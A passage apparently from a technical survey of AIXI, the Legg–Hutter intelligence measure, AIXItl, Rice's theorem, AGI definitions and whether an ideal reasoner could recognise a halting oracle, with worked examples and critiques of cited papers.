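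These random answers block the diagonal argument. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is when the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Similarly, a program designed to contradict a predictor with this oracle can end up outputting random bits, for which 1/2 is the correct prediction.

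If a program has some chance of never halting, the oracle divides that probability between the possible outputs in some consistent way, so its answers do not always reveal whether a program halts. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 if another program p halts, and otherwise runs for ever. Even if p never halts, the oracle may treat the first program as if it always output 1.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. To choose between two actions, an agent describes a program that outputs 1 with a probability of

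½ × (1 + value of A − value of B),

where the values lie between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either answer is fine. Ties therefore cause no difficulty, and they even explain how rational players can behave randomly. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time, which makes sense for a player only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same.

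Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so the strategies can be too. Wyeth and colleagues show that agents using these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they start without knowing the rules or that other players exist. In this general case the agents need to explore more than AIXI does, so from time to time they pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true.

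This solves the mathematical problem, but it replaces AIXI with a different agent whose hypotheses may use a reflective oracle. All the players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that assumption, though they consider it reasonable for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. No ordinary program can play these strategies exactly, and approximations to them still converge without any indication of when they have done so.

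Kusum found another advantage of reflective oracles for prediction. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, though a version with normalised probabilities learns it. The best predictor with a reflective oracle also learns it, because one of its hypotheses copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and applies the rule to the even bits. The regret bound then ensures the predictor does nearly as well as this hypothesis.

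### Death or ignorance?

AIXI's original mixture leaves some probability that no more percepts will arrive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets this as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Under the recursive value function, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. An agent that knows its environment and receives only rewards between −1 and 0 would therefore seek death, since 0 is the highest reward it can get. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this interpretation to an agent's policy, where any probability not assigned to an action is the chance that the agent stops acting.

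In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest that the missing probability could instead represent complete ignorance about what happens next. The agent then considers every way of distributing that probability among possible futures and judges an action by the worst of them. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the reward in the worst future is always 0, and the result is the same as the recursive value.

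The paper describes an environment with two actions in which the interpretations give different results. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the environment ends before giving it. The discounts on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Value if ending means death | Value if ending means ignorance and rewards are never below 1 |
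|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The safe policy is better under the death interpretation, but the risky policy is better under the ignorance interpretation, because even the worst future gives a reward of 1 at each step.

The ignorance interpretation seems to fit the source of the missing probability better. Probability is missing because some programs stall and nobody can remove them all, which has no obvious connection with danger to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Their worst-case values also have the advantage of being semicomputable under fairly general conditions, while values under the death interpretation may not be if rewards can be negative. But they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

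### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose each action. The basic idea in his original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, is to run all these programs at every turn and use the best output.

AIXItl has to compare the programs' outputs without calculating AIXI's values, so each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A program whose estimates were too high could be chosen every time, so AIXItl first searches for formal proofs, up to a certain length, that a program never overestimates. It then runs only the programs with such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate.

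Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The word "effectively" limits the comparison to estimates that programs can justify by proof. A program might choose excellent actions but have no short enough proof, or no proof at all in the chosen formal system. According to Wyeth and Hutter, whether AIXItl converges to the ideal as its limits increase also depends on that system's strength.

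AIXItl takes about t × 2ˡ steps to choose each action, in addition to the initial search for proofs. Doubling the time limit t, or allowing programs to be one bit longer, doubles the number of steps. If programs can be up to 1,000 bits long, about as much as 125 letters of text, AIXItl has to run roughly 10³⁰¹ of them before every action. A one-megabyte program is far longer, at about eight million bits.

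Even with enough computing power, AIXItl would be a deterministic program, so in some environment it earns nothing while either "always press A" or "always press B" earns the maximum reward. This is compatible with Hutter's guarantee, which, like AIXI's optimality, concerns expected reward under the mixture, not success in every environment.

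## Measuring the intelligence of a program

AIXI picks the actions with the highest average reward over all its hypothetical environments, and the same kind of average can serve as a score for any other agent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed this score as a definition of machine intelligence. The paper condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

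### The Legg–Hutter measure

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. The sum includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so it needs no discounts.

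Each extra bit in an environment's description halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. For example, an IQ test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Agents that prefer simple explanations do well on average only if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

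Three environments are enough to show how the scoring works. In each, the agent presses button A or B at every step, and the available reward is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. Only A earns the reward in the first environment, and only B does in the second. In the third, the agent earns it by pressing a different button from the one it pressed at the previous step, so the first press earns nothing. Suppose the shortest descriptions of these environments are 3, 3 and 5 bits long.

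One agent always presses A. Another, the switcher, starts with A, repeats any press that earned a reward and changes buttons after any that didn't. A third, the planner, knows the three environments and their weights, and at each step works out which button has the best prospects.

| Environment | Weight | Always A | Switcher | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B pays | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
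| Changing buttons pays | 1/32 | 0 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| Score | | 0.125 | 0.198 | 0.199 |

In the third environment, the switcher earns a reward at every second step, so its rewards add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The planner presses A, then B, then B again. If the third press earns nothing, the planner has to alternate to earn rewards, and does so from then on. No agent can score higher than the planner on this set of environments.

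### The highest score

The planner is a small version of AIXI that any computer can run, because it considers only three environments. The full sum has infinitely many environments, and the agent with the highest score is a version of AIXI that uses the same environments and weights. Every environment in the sum is computable, but this agent is not, because for every program the sum includes an environment that rewards an agent only for departing from what that program does.

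Programs can still get as close to the top score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. A program can follow a finite table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps, and if k is large enough, the remaining rewards hardly matter. No program reaches the top score, so there is always a more intelligent one.

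Legg and Hutter mention a possible way to detect non-computable minds. If people scored above a limit that feasible machines could not exceed, they write, people would have to contain something non-computable. But programs in general can get arbitrarily close to the top score. Programs of a given length do have a limit below the top score, since there are only finitely many of them, but a person who beat that limit might just be running a longer program.

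An ability that is useful only in non-computable environments does not count toward the measure. For example, an examiner with a halting oracle could show the agent programs and reward correct answers about whether they halt. No program can simulate this examiner, so the quiz is not in the sum, and answering every question correctly does not raise the agent's score.

A halting oracle could raise an agent's score, because some computable environments reward knowing whether a program halts. For example, an environment might show the agent a program and offer a choice between a reward of 1/2 now and a reward of 1 if and when the program halts. This environment is computable because a computer only has to run the program and give the reward if it halts. An agent with a halting oracle would always choose correctly.

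Legg and Hutter leave out non-computable environments partly because no computer could run a test in one, and partly because they know of no evidence that physics is non-computable. They suggest that if someone discovered a non-computable process, a new measure could use the more powerful model of computation. As with the current measure, the best agent would need more computational power than its environments, so if the environments could use a halting oracle, the agent would need a stronger one.

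### Estimating the score

No program can calculate Υ, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. A program also can't pick out all the valid environments, because it can't always tell which candidates will stall. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable".

Legg and Hutter compare their measure to the definition of a random sequence, which is a sequence with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians check for many. If passing those checks were the definition, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Similarly, they suggest testing an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments while keeping the full sum as the definition of intelligence.

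The analogy is a good defence of uncomputable definitions in general, but a weaker defence of this definition of intelligence. An agent's score depends on the universal machine used to define complexity, while the randomness of an infinite sequence does not.

### Rigging the score

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the universal machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large.

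Adding one environment to the toy example shows the problem. In this environment, the agent receives the reward on offer at every even-numbered step as long as it has never pressed B. Always pressing A earns 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The switcher gets nothing, because its first press earns no reward and it then presses B. We can choose a universal machine on which this environment has a one-bit description and every other description is one bit longer than before. Always pressing A then scores about 0.23, and the switcher scores about 0.10.

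Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, some universal machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their construction uses an environment that acts like the usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the chosen behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. If this environment has enough weight, deviating is worthwhile only when the expected reward from following the behaviour is almost zero. An agent that never deviates cannot learn from experience whether deviating would end its rewards. An AIXI that uses such a machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary one.

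The reverse is even easier to prove. AIXI defined on any machine takes some first action. Another machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to the maximum reward. On this second machine, the same AIXI scores almost 0 and some very simple agents score almost 1.

Solomonoff predictors with different machines tend to agree eventually because they all see the same data, but agents that act differently see different data, so a bad starting assumption can last forever. Leike and Hutter consider their own machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

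Using a long description to set up the machine is not much of a safeguard either. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of at most 100 bits of complexity almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve letters of text, so small changes to the machine can decide which environments matter.

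### Powerful predictors have to be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, found obstacles both to designing a simple program that is very intelligent and to proving that it is, which might otherwise have been an alternative if nobody can calculate an agent's score. He considered programs that predict the next bit of a sequence, and counted a sequence as learned if the program makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

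Putnam's construction shows that for every predictor there is a computable sequence that it always gets wrong. Legg's first result comes from measuring how long a program for that sequence has to be. The program contains the predictor and a few instructions for reversing each prediction, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore have a complexity of at least roughly a million bits. Otherwise, the sequence it always gets wrong would be one of those it is supposed to learn.

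A predictor about n bits long can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It needs to contain one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. At each step it runs all the programs of up to n bits until that many of them have printed enough bits, then uses one that fits the data to predict the next bit. Eventually only the programs that print forever will have printed enough, and the predictor settles on a correct one. The number takes about n bits to write down, and no program can calculate it for every n.

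Legg's second result is that beyond some value of n, no proof can establish that any particular predictor learns all these sequences. Suppose n is a billion, and a short program searches through every proof in some consistent formal system until it finds a proof that some predictor has this ability, then prints that predictor. As in the proof that Kolmogorov complexity is non-computable, if the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor that cannot have one. The search therefore never succeeds, although such predictors exist. Legg estimates that reasonable formal systems reach this limit when n is about 1,000.

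Both results extend to agents that act, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. But they are about learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity, which is a very demanding standard. Legg also shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can print the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore so slow to compute that nobody is likely to encounter one.

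That short predictor is impractically slow, since it runs all programs of up to n bits before making its next prediction. If the complexity of both predictors and sequences includes running time, the first result holds again, and powerful predictors must be complex in this new sense. The theorems are a good reason not to expect a short, fast program that provably learns everything, but they don't rule out a program that learns most of what people care about, or a proof that it learns some narrower class of patterns.

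### Rice's theorem

Testing whether a program has one particular ability is a more modest aim, but in 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can do this for all programs. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what output a program gives for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

Take the ability to multiply any two whole numbers, and suppose a program T could tell which programs have it. To find out whether some program p halts on input i, write a new program q that works as follows:

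1. Run p on i and ignore the result.
2. If p halts, read two numbers and multiply them.

If p halts on i, q can multiply any two numbers. If p never halts on i, q never gets to the second step and can't multiply anything. T's result for q would therefore show whether p halts on i, so T would solve the halting problem.

The same proof works for any ability that a program lacks if it never answers. A few properties, such as never giving a harmful answer, instead hold for a program that never answers. For this property, the second step of q should give a harmful answer, so that q is harmless exactly if p never halts.

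So no general method can determine whether a program speaks French, plays perfect chess on boards of every size or has a Legg–Hutter score above 1/2. However, one can determine whether a program answers a given question correctly within a time limit, such as a million steps, by running it for that long.

The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. A programmer can prove by induction that a routine for long multiplication always works. A tester can examine every program, as long as it sometimes returns "don't know". Another approach is to accept only programs that come with a proof of the desired property, as AIXItl does. This rejects some good programs, but accepts no bad ones if the proofs are sound.

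*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws from these theorems the much stronger conclusion that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This does not follow. As with the Game of Life, anyone with a copy of the system, its input and its random bits can find out what it does next by running it.

### AI systems built to halt

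Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to whether an AI system always does what its designers intended. They assume the designers have written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. No program can determine, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Melo and colleagues say this result restates established theorems, and that designers should respond by building systems that are certain to halt.

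Many neural networks qualify because they perform a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input is always L bits long, one can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and show each result to the judge. The question is then decidable but hardly tractable, since 300 bits of input give 2³⁰⁰ cases, as many as there were rotas for the 300 nurses.

A less demanding method is to run the judge on each of the system's outputs and replace any it rejects with a harmless standard reply. This guarantees acceptable outputs without testing in advance. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

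An AI agent that calls a language model repeatedly may never stop, even if each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to finish after a set number of steps, which guarantees that it halts. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward, but an agent trained with this penalty might not respond to it as intended.

They overstate their case when they write that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program p for n steps, and prints "bad" if p has halted by then and "good" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever prints "bad" would require deciding whether p halts. Exhaustive checking also requires a limit on input size, as in their neural network example.

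### Definitions that people can apply

Counting running time as part of an environment's complexity is one way to make the Legg–Hutter measure computable. Legg and Hutter suggest either replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, or using Schmidhuber's speed prior. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which measures the complexity of its questions by Kt, has produced usable results with people. In one question, the test-taker must find the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because every second letter comes from the series a, c, e, g. The C-Test only involves completing patterns, so it cannot measure how well an agent explores or plans.

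Counting computation time gives less weight to environments that are simple to describe but slow to compute, though the result still depends on the choice of reference machine. Some definitions limit the agent's resources instead. Legg and Hutter object that if a new kind of computer made machines much more powerful, it would be odd to deny that they were intelligent. They also argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than people just because its brain was smaller. These are reasonable objections to making efficiency part of the definition, though efficiency still matters in practice because it affects how much a program costs to run.

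In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, allowing for what a system already knew and how much it practised. If two programs with the same initial knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. His formal definition also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. In practice he tests systems with puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as counting and recognising objects. This makes comparisons with people fairer, but it ties the test to human starting knowledge and to tasks that people find natural.

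*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a program in ten areas, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used theory of human intelligence. Each area contributes up to 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

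Anyone can apply this definition, because it consists of finitely many kinds of task that people can mark. It still requires an arbitrary choice, but of weights for the ten areas rather than of a universal machine. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore considers other ways of averaging the scores, to reward consistent ability across all the areas. Using the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores would reduce its result from 57% to 0.

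*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly whom it compares machines with, but notes that it leaves open whether a system may rely on prompting from a person. In 2007, Legg and Hutter raised a more basic objection to giving machines tests designed for people. A machine might consist of separate programs for each type of question and be useless at anything else. Testers can safely assume this isn't true of a person. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by describing tasks instead of fixing a list of questions, and by recommending that testers reword questions a system may have seen in training.

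The definition also leaves out physical skills, and most of its examples are specific to English. It loses more generality at the top of the scale, because two systems could both score 100% and still differ enormously in what they can do.

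## Reasoning about a world that may not be computable

Legg and Hutter left non-computable environments out of their measure partly because they knew of no evidence that physics is non-computable. Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, asked how an ideal reasoner would respond if such evidence turned up. He imagined that aliens offer to sell Earth black boxes that each answer one halting question an hour. They hand over a free sample but don't let anyone open it. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and never find a mistake, so many people come to believe that it is a halting oracle and want to buy one.

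In a thought experiment by Dai, aliens offer to sell a device that they claim answers every halting question correctly, and an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. The AI uses Solomonoff induction, which treats every program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. No program answers every halting question correctly, so the AI gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and attributes the sample's perfect record to luck. Enough evidence could convince people that the claim is true, and Dai concluded that Solomonoff induction fails to capture what we mean by learning from experience.

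The AI could explain the box's answers without appealing to luck. One of its hypotheses is that the box runs each program for a fixed number of steps, such as a tower of a thousand 10s, and answers "never halts" if the program is still going. A program that does this is short, although no real device could run it in time. The six-state machine that halts after even more steps would refute this hypothesis, but the AI could then switch to a larger number. The AI would also predict the box very well. About 20 bits are enough to reproduce the answers for the first million programs, so the regret bound limits its total loss on them to about 20 bits plus a fixed amount. It would come to expect correct answers without ever believing that the box is an oracle.

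### A string that every prior neglects

If the AI's hypotheses could use a halting oracle, the AI could believe the aliens, but it would then give zero probability to a box that answers halting questions about machines with halting oracles. Dai (2009) argued in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* that every formally defined prior has a gap of this kind. For any prior P, let x be the first string, searching from the shortest up, to which P gives a probability of at most 2^(−1,000,000). That sentence and a definition of P together form a short, complete description of x. If things with short descriptions deserve more probability, x deserves far more than P gives it. Dai's own threshold was far smaller, one divided by a tower of more than seven trillion 3s.

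When P is Solomonoff's prior, x is about a million bits long and looks like a record of coin tosses. No short program prints x, because P would then give it a higher probability. But a paragraph of English can define x, and a machine with a halting oracle could find it by checking the strings in order.

Dai also gave a version that assumes nothing about short descriptions. In slightly simplified form, it uses a second prior, P′. For each whole number n, P′ gives a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ to the first string that P gives a probability of at most 4⁻ⁿ. P′ therefore gives that string at least 2ⁿ times the probability that P does. This factor has no upper limit as n grows, so P has no regret bound against P′.

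Readers of Dai's later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), objected that a description of x must include a description of P, so x is only as simple as P. This defeats the argument if describing P takes more than about a million bits. But lowering the threshold restores the argument, so it works against any prior that someone could write down.

Another reader asked why x should have a higher probability. Dai replied that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that finds x and shows it to us. That is true, but without an oracle, neither people nor the AI could tell x from a million random bits.

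### Predicting without believing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai in the 2009 discussion that Solomonoff induction is meant to predict the universe as well as any computable method, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. If human thinking is computable, then people's reasoning about oracles is one of the programs in the mixture, and the regret bound guarantees that Solomonoff induction predicts nearly as well as those people on any data.

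A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* shows how this could work for the aliens' box. A hypothesis can read the box's answers as part of its data. It then predicts that any program the box has labelled "never halts" will still be running at every later check, and gives each other program a small chance of halting at each step. The hypothesis is computable because it reads the answers instead of working them out, and it predicts well if the box is an oracle.

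Similarly, suppose two boxes take turns printing the digits of Chaitin's Ω, so that each digit appears twice. A program can treat the first box's digits as coin tosses and predict that the second box will copy them. Over a thousand digits from each box, it loses 1,000 bits, while guessing every digit would lose 2,000. Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits plus a fixed amount, so it benefits from the connection between the boxes even though no program can compute what either will print. This bound applies only to the total loss, and as Kusum's example of repeated bits showed, Solomonoff induction without normalised probabilities may never become confident about every copy.

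Yudkowsky's reply implies that people can beat Solomonoff induction only if they are not computable themselves. Dai accepted this for a prediction game but asked about a person who uses one of the boxes. If the AI also sees the box's answers, the person's method is a program that takes those answers as input, so the bound still applies. If the person keeps the answers secret, they may well win, as might anyone with private information.

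Dai then suggested scoring predictors by the number of correct guesses instead of by log loss. A being with a strong enough oracle could make every bit the opposite of Solomonoff induction's guess, as in Putnam's construction. The rule "always guess 0" is right whenever Solomonoff induction guesses 1, which happens infinitely often, so this trivial program beats Solomonoff induction by an unlimited margin.

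Yudkowsky considered this scoring unfair because it ignores how confident each guess was. Tossing a coin loses exactly one bit per round. Solomonoff induction loses slightly more in each round of this game, but the regret bound limits the total excess, so its probabilities must approach 1/2. A gambler who bet less when less confident would soon bet almost nothing.

Another of Dai's examples doesn't need an opponent. The data are runs of 1s, each followed by a 0, and the lengths of the runs are the busy beaver numbers for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on states. In each round, betting on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while betting on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The runs quickly become so long that a person should always bet on 1. An agent that uses Solomonoff's probabilities bets on 0 whenever they put the chance of a 0 above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This includes rounds that are easy to describe, such as the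 one where a 0 would make the current run twice as long as the last. From some point on, all these bets fail, and the agent falls further behind someone who always bets on 1.

So a computable person can do better than Solomonoff induction if the score is money and the world is not computable. The regret bound applies to log loss, and the rule "always bet on 1" wins without assigning any computable probabilities to the bits. The example has no practical importance, since the fourth run would outlast the universe. Yudkowsky's reply has a more practical weakness, because an AI that people could build would use a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction, which has no such guarantee.

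The regret bound also doesn't cover events outside the data. Suppose Alice wants to know whether a certain program will ever halt, even if that happens long after everyone has died. If she believes the box is an oracle, its answer settles the question. The AI's hypotheses may predict everything it will ever observe and still disagree about what the program does afterwards, so good predictions don't show which is right. In his 2012 list, Dai left open whether an agent with such beliefs would be good enough in practice.

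### Testing the box

In 1958 Martin Davis asked how we could rule out extraterrestrial visitors one day bringing us an oracle. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil quote his question in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* and consider how to test a halting oracle from its answers alone. If the oracle wrongly says that a program never halts, anyone who runs the program for long enough will discover the mistake. But a program that it wrongly says will halt keeps running, and whoever supplied the oracle can always ask for more time. Sometimes a mathematician can prove that the program never halts, but no proof system can do this in every case.

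The test improves if the box must also give the number of steps before a program halts, because running the program for that many steps will also expose a false "halts". Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, studied programs that test theories and can go on receiving data forever. They proved that, for some theories whose predictions no program can derive, such a tester will eventually reject the theory if it is false and never reject it if it is true. The tester only has to check the box's answers after receiving them.

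If the box answers only "halts" or "never halts", no program can reliably recognise an oracle, even eventually. Suppose a program's verdict settled permanently on "oracle" exactly when all the box's answers were right. With a true oracle, the verdict would stop changing after some question. One could then go through every possible series of later answers and discard each one as soon as the verdict changed. Because every question has only two possible answers, all the series that begin with a given mistake would be discarded after finitely many questions. Only the correct answers would survive, so this procedure would solve the halting problem. The same reasoning underlies Kelly and Schulte's theorem, which covers every non-computable theory that predicts one definite series of yes-or-no results.

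Real testers also see only finitely many answers, and some program could always produce those answers. Tim Chow, in *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004), imagined rival visitors who warn that the sellers are charlatans. The rivals say the sellers have followed human mathematics closely and stored the right answer to every question that people can check. The rivals instead offer an ordinary computer 10¹⁰⁰ times more powerful than ours.

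Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, similarly doubted that people could tell whether the box was a true oracle. It might solve problems that people have already solved only because it is a fast computer. If people can quickly check its solutions to new problems, those problems are in NP, so the box might just have an efficient method for NP problems. Finney found it much easier to imagine that P = NP than that a true oracle exists, though he added that a box that solved every problem it was given would probably be worth the money anyway.

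The box's response time could be another clue. Leitsch and colleagues suggest preparing questions whose answers people have already proved, some with short proofs and some with very long ones. If the box answered them all correctly and equally quickly, it would not seem to be searching for proofs. But the charlatans could also pass this test by using stored answers.

Dmytro Taranovsky, in *Re: On Hypercomputation* (2004), thought that people could reasonably accept results from a non-computable process if the results formed a coherent network and people could follow most of the proofs. This test is demanding because testers can ask questions that the sellers didn't anticipate. For instance, whenever the box reports that a proof exists, a tester can ask for the proof bit by bit and check it. Passing many such tests would be good evidence that the box is reliable on the kinds of questions people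 ask, but it would not show that the box works for programs of every length. In *On Hypercomputation*, Taranovsky points out that a true oracle must work even when the program's length exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A box that works only up to some fixed length is compatible with the physical Church–Turing thesis and could be almost as useful.

An ordinary calculator has also passed only finitely many tests. People trust it on sums they have never checked because they know how it works. *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004) allows that the case would be different if the aliens explained their machine. A well-confirmed physical theory that implied the box was an oracle would be better evidence than any list of answers. But testing the theory could raise the same problem. Taranovsky's *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis* notes that if the theory implied that some physical constant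 was a particular non-computable number, measurements could not rule out that the constant was actually a different number.

### Two entangled provers

The sellers could support a "halts" answer with an interactive proof, rather than only ask people to wait. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time questions a prover who may have unlimited computing power but may also be lying. For example, suppose the prover claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same apart from their labels, it can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

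With two provers, the checker can compare their answers, like a detective who questions suspects separately. The provers may plan together beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. They may also share entangled particles, which can't carry messages but can give measurement results that match in ways no advance plan could produce. In "MIP* = RE", Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved that two provers with entanglement can convince the checker that a program halts, however long the program runs first. MIP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers such provers can demonstrate, and RE is the class whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm, such as whether a given program halts.

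The checker turns the program p into a game. In each round, the checker sends every prover a random question and accepts or rejects their answers. If p halts, the provers have a strategy that wins with certainty, or as close to it as they like. If p never halts, no strategy wins more than half the time. The time needed to prepare and judge a round depends on the length of p, not on how long p runs.

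In outline, the construction uses an endless series of games. In game n, the checker runs p for n steps and accepts at once if p has halted. Otherwise, the checker plays a compressed version of a later game in the series. Compression moves most of the checker's work to the provers, who generate the questions themselves by measuring their entangled particles and supply proofs that the checker can test by reading a few places. Lin (2025) explains in *MIPco=coRE* that compression preserves the difference between a winnable game and one that the provers lose at least half the time, though the provers may need more entanglement. If p halts, the series reaches a game that the checker accepts. If p never halts, no finite amount of entanglement lets the provers win more than half the time.

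Provers of this kind can't demonstrate in general that a program never halts. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains why. A program can list more and more of the possible quantum strategies and calculate how often each one wins, so it will eventually find a strategy that wins more than half the time if there is one. The provers can therefore establish only what a program could eventually confirm. This limit depends on the mathematical model of entanglement. In the usual model, each prover measures a separate system. Lin studied a broader model in which both measure one system, in ways that do not interfere with each other. In that model, the provers can demonstrate exactly the statements that a program could eventually refute if they were false, such as that a given program never halts.

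*Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes the original theorem as a time-limited physical experiment that certifies an event with no time limit. For every "halts" answer, a tester could therefore ask for two entangled boxes, keep them too far apart to exchange signals in time, and have them play the game. This would catch false "halts" answers, which the tester cannot catch by waiting for the program to stop. But the boxes need more entanglement the longer the program runs, and for the six-state record holder the universe doesn't contain enough particles. Winning would also show only that the program halts, not that the boxes have access to an oracle, because boxes that had run the program to the end could play just as well.

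### Priors that include oracles

Even perfect evidence could not persuade a reasoner that an oracle exists if its prior excludes oracles. In 2005 Dai considered a prior based on descriptions in the language of formal set theory instead of programs. If the language has n symbols, each description of length k adds n⁻ᵏ to the weight of the thing it describes. Set theory can define halting oracles and the oracles at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so this prior would give them all some weight.

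The language of set theory can't define its own truths. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive formal language can, because it would then contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. A device that correctly judges every statement of set theory therefore has no description in the language and gets zero weight. A commenter on Dai's 2012 list suggested that zero is the right weight, because a device that could judge every statement about its own universe would face a paradox when asked about its own output. Dai replied that his device judges only the statements of one language, while describing the universe that contains it would take a richer one.

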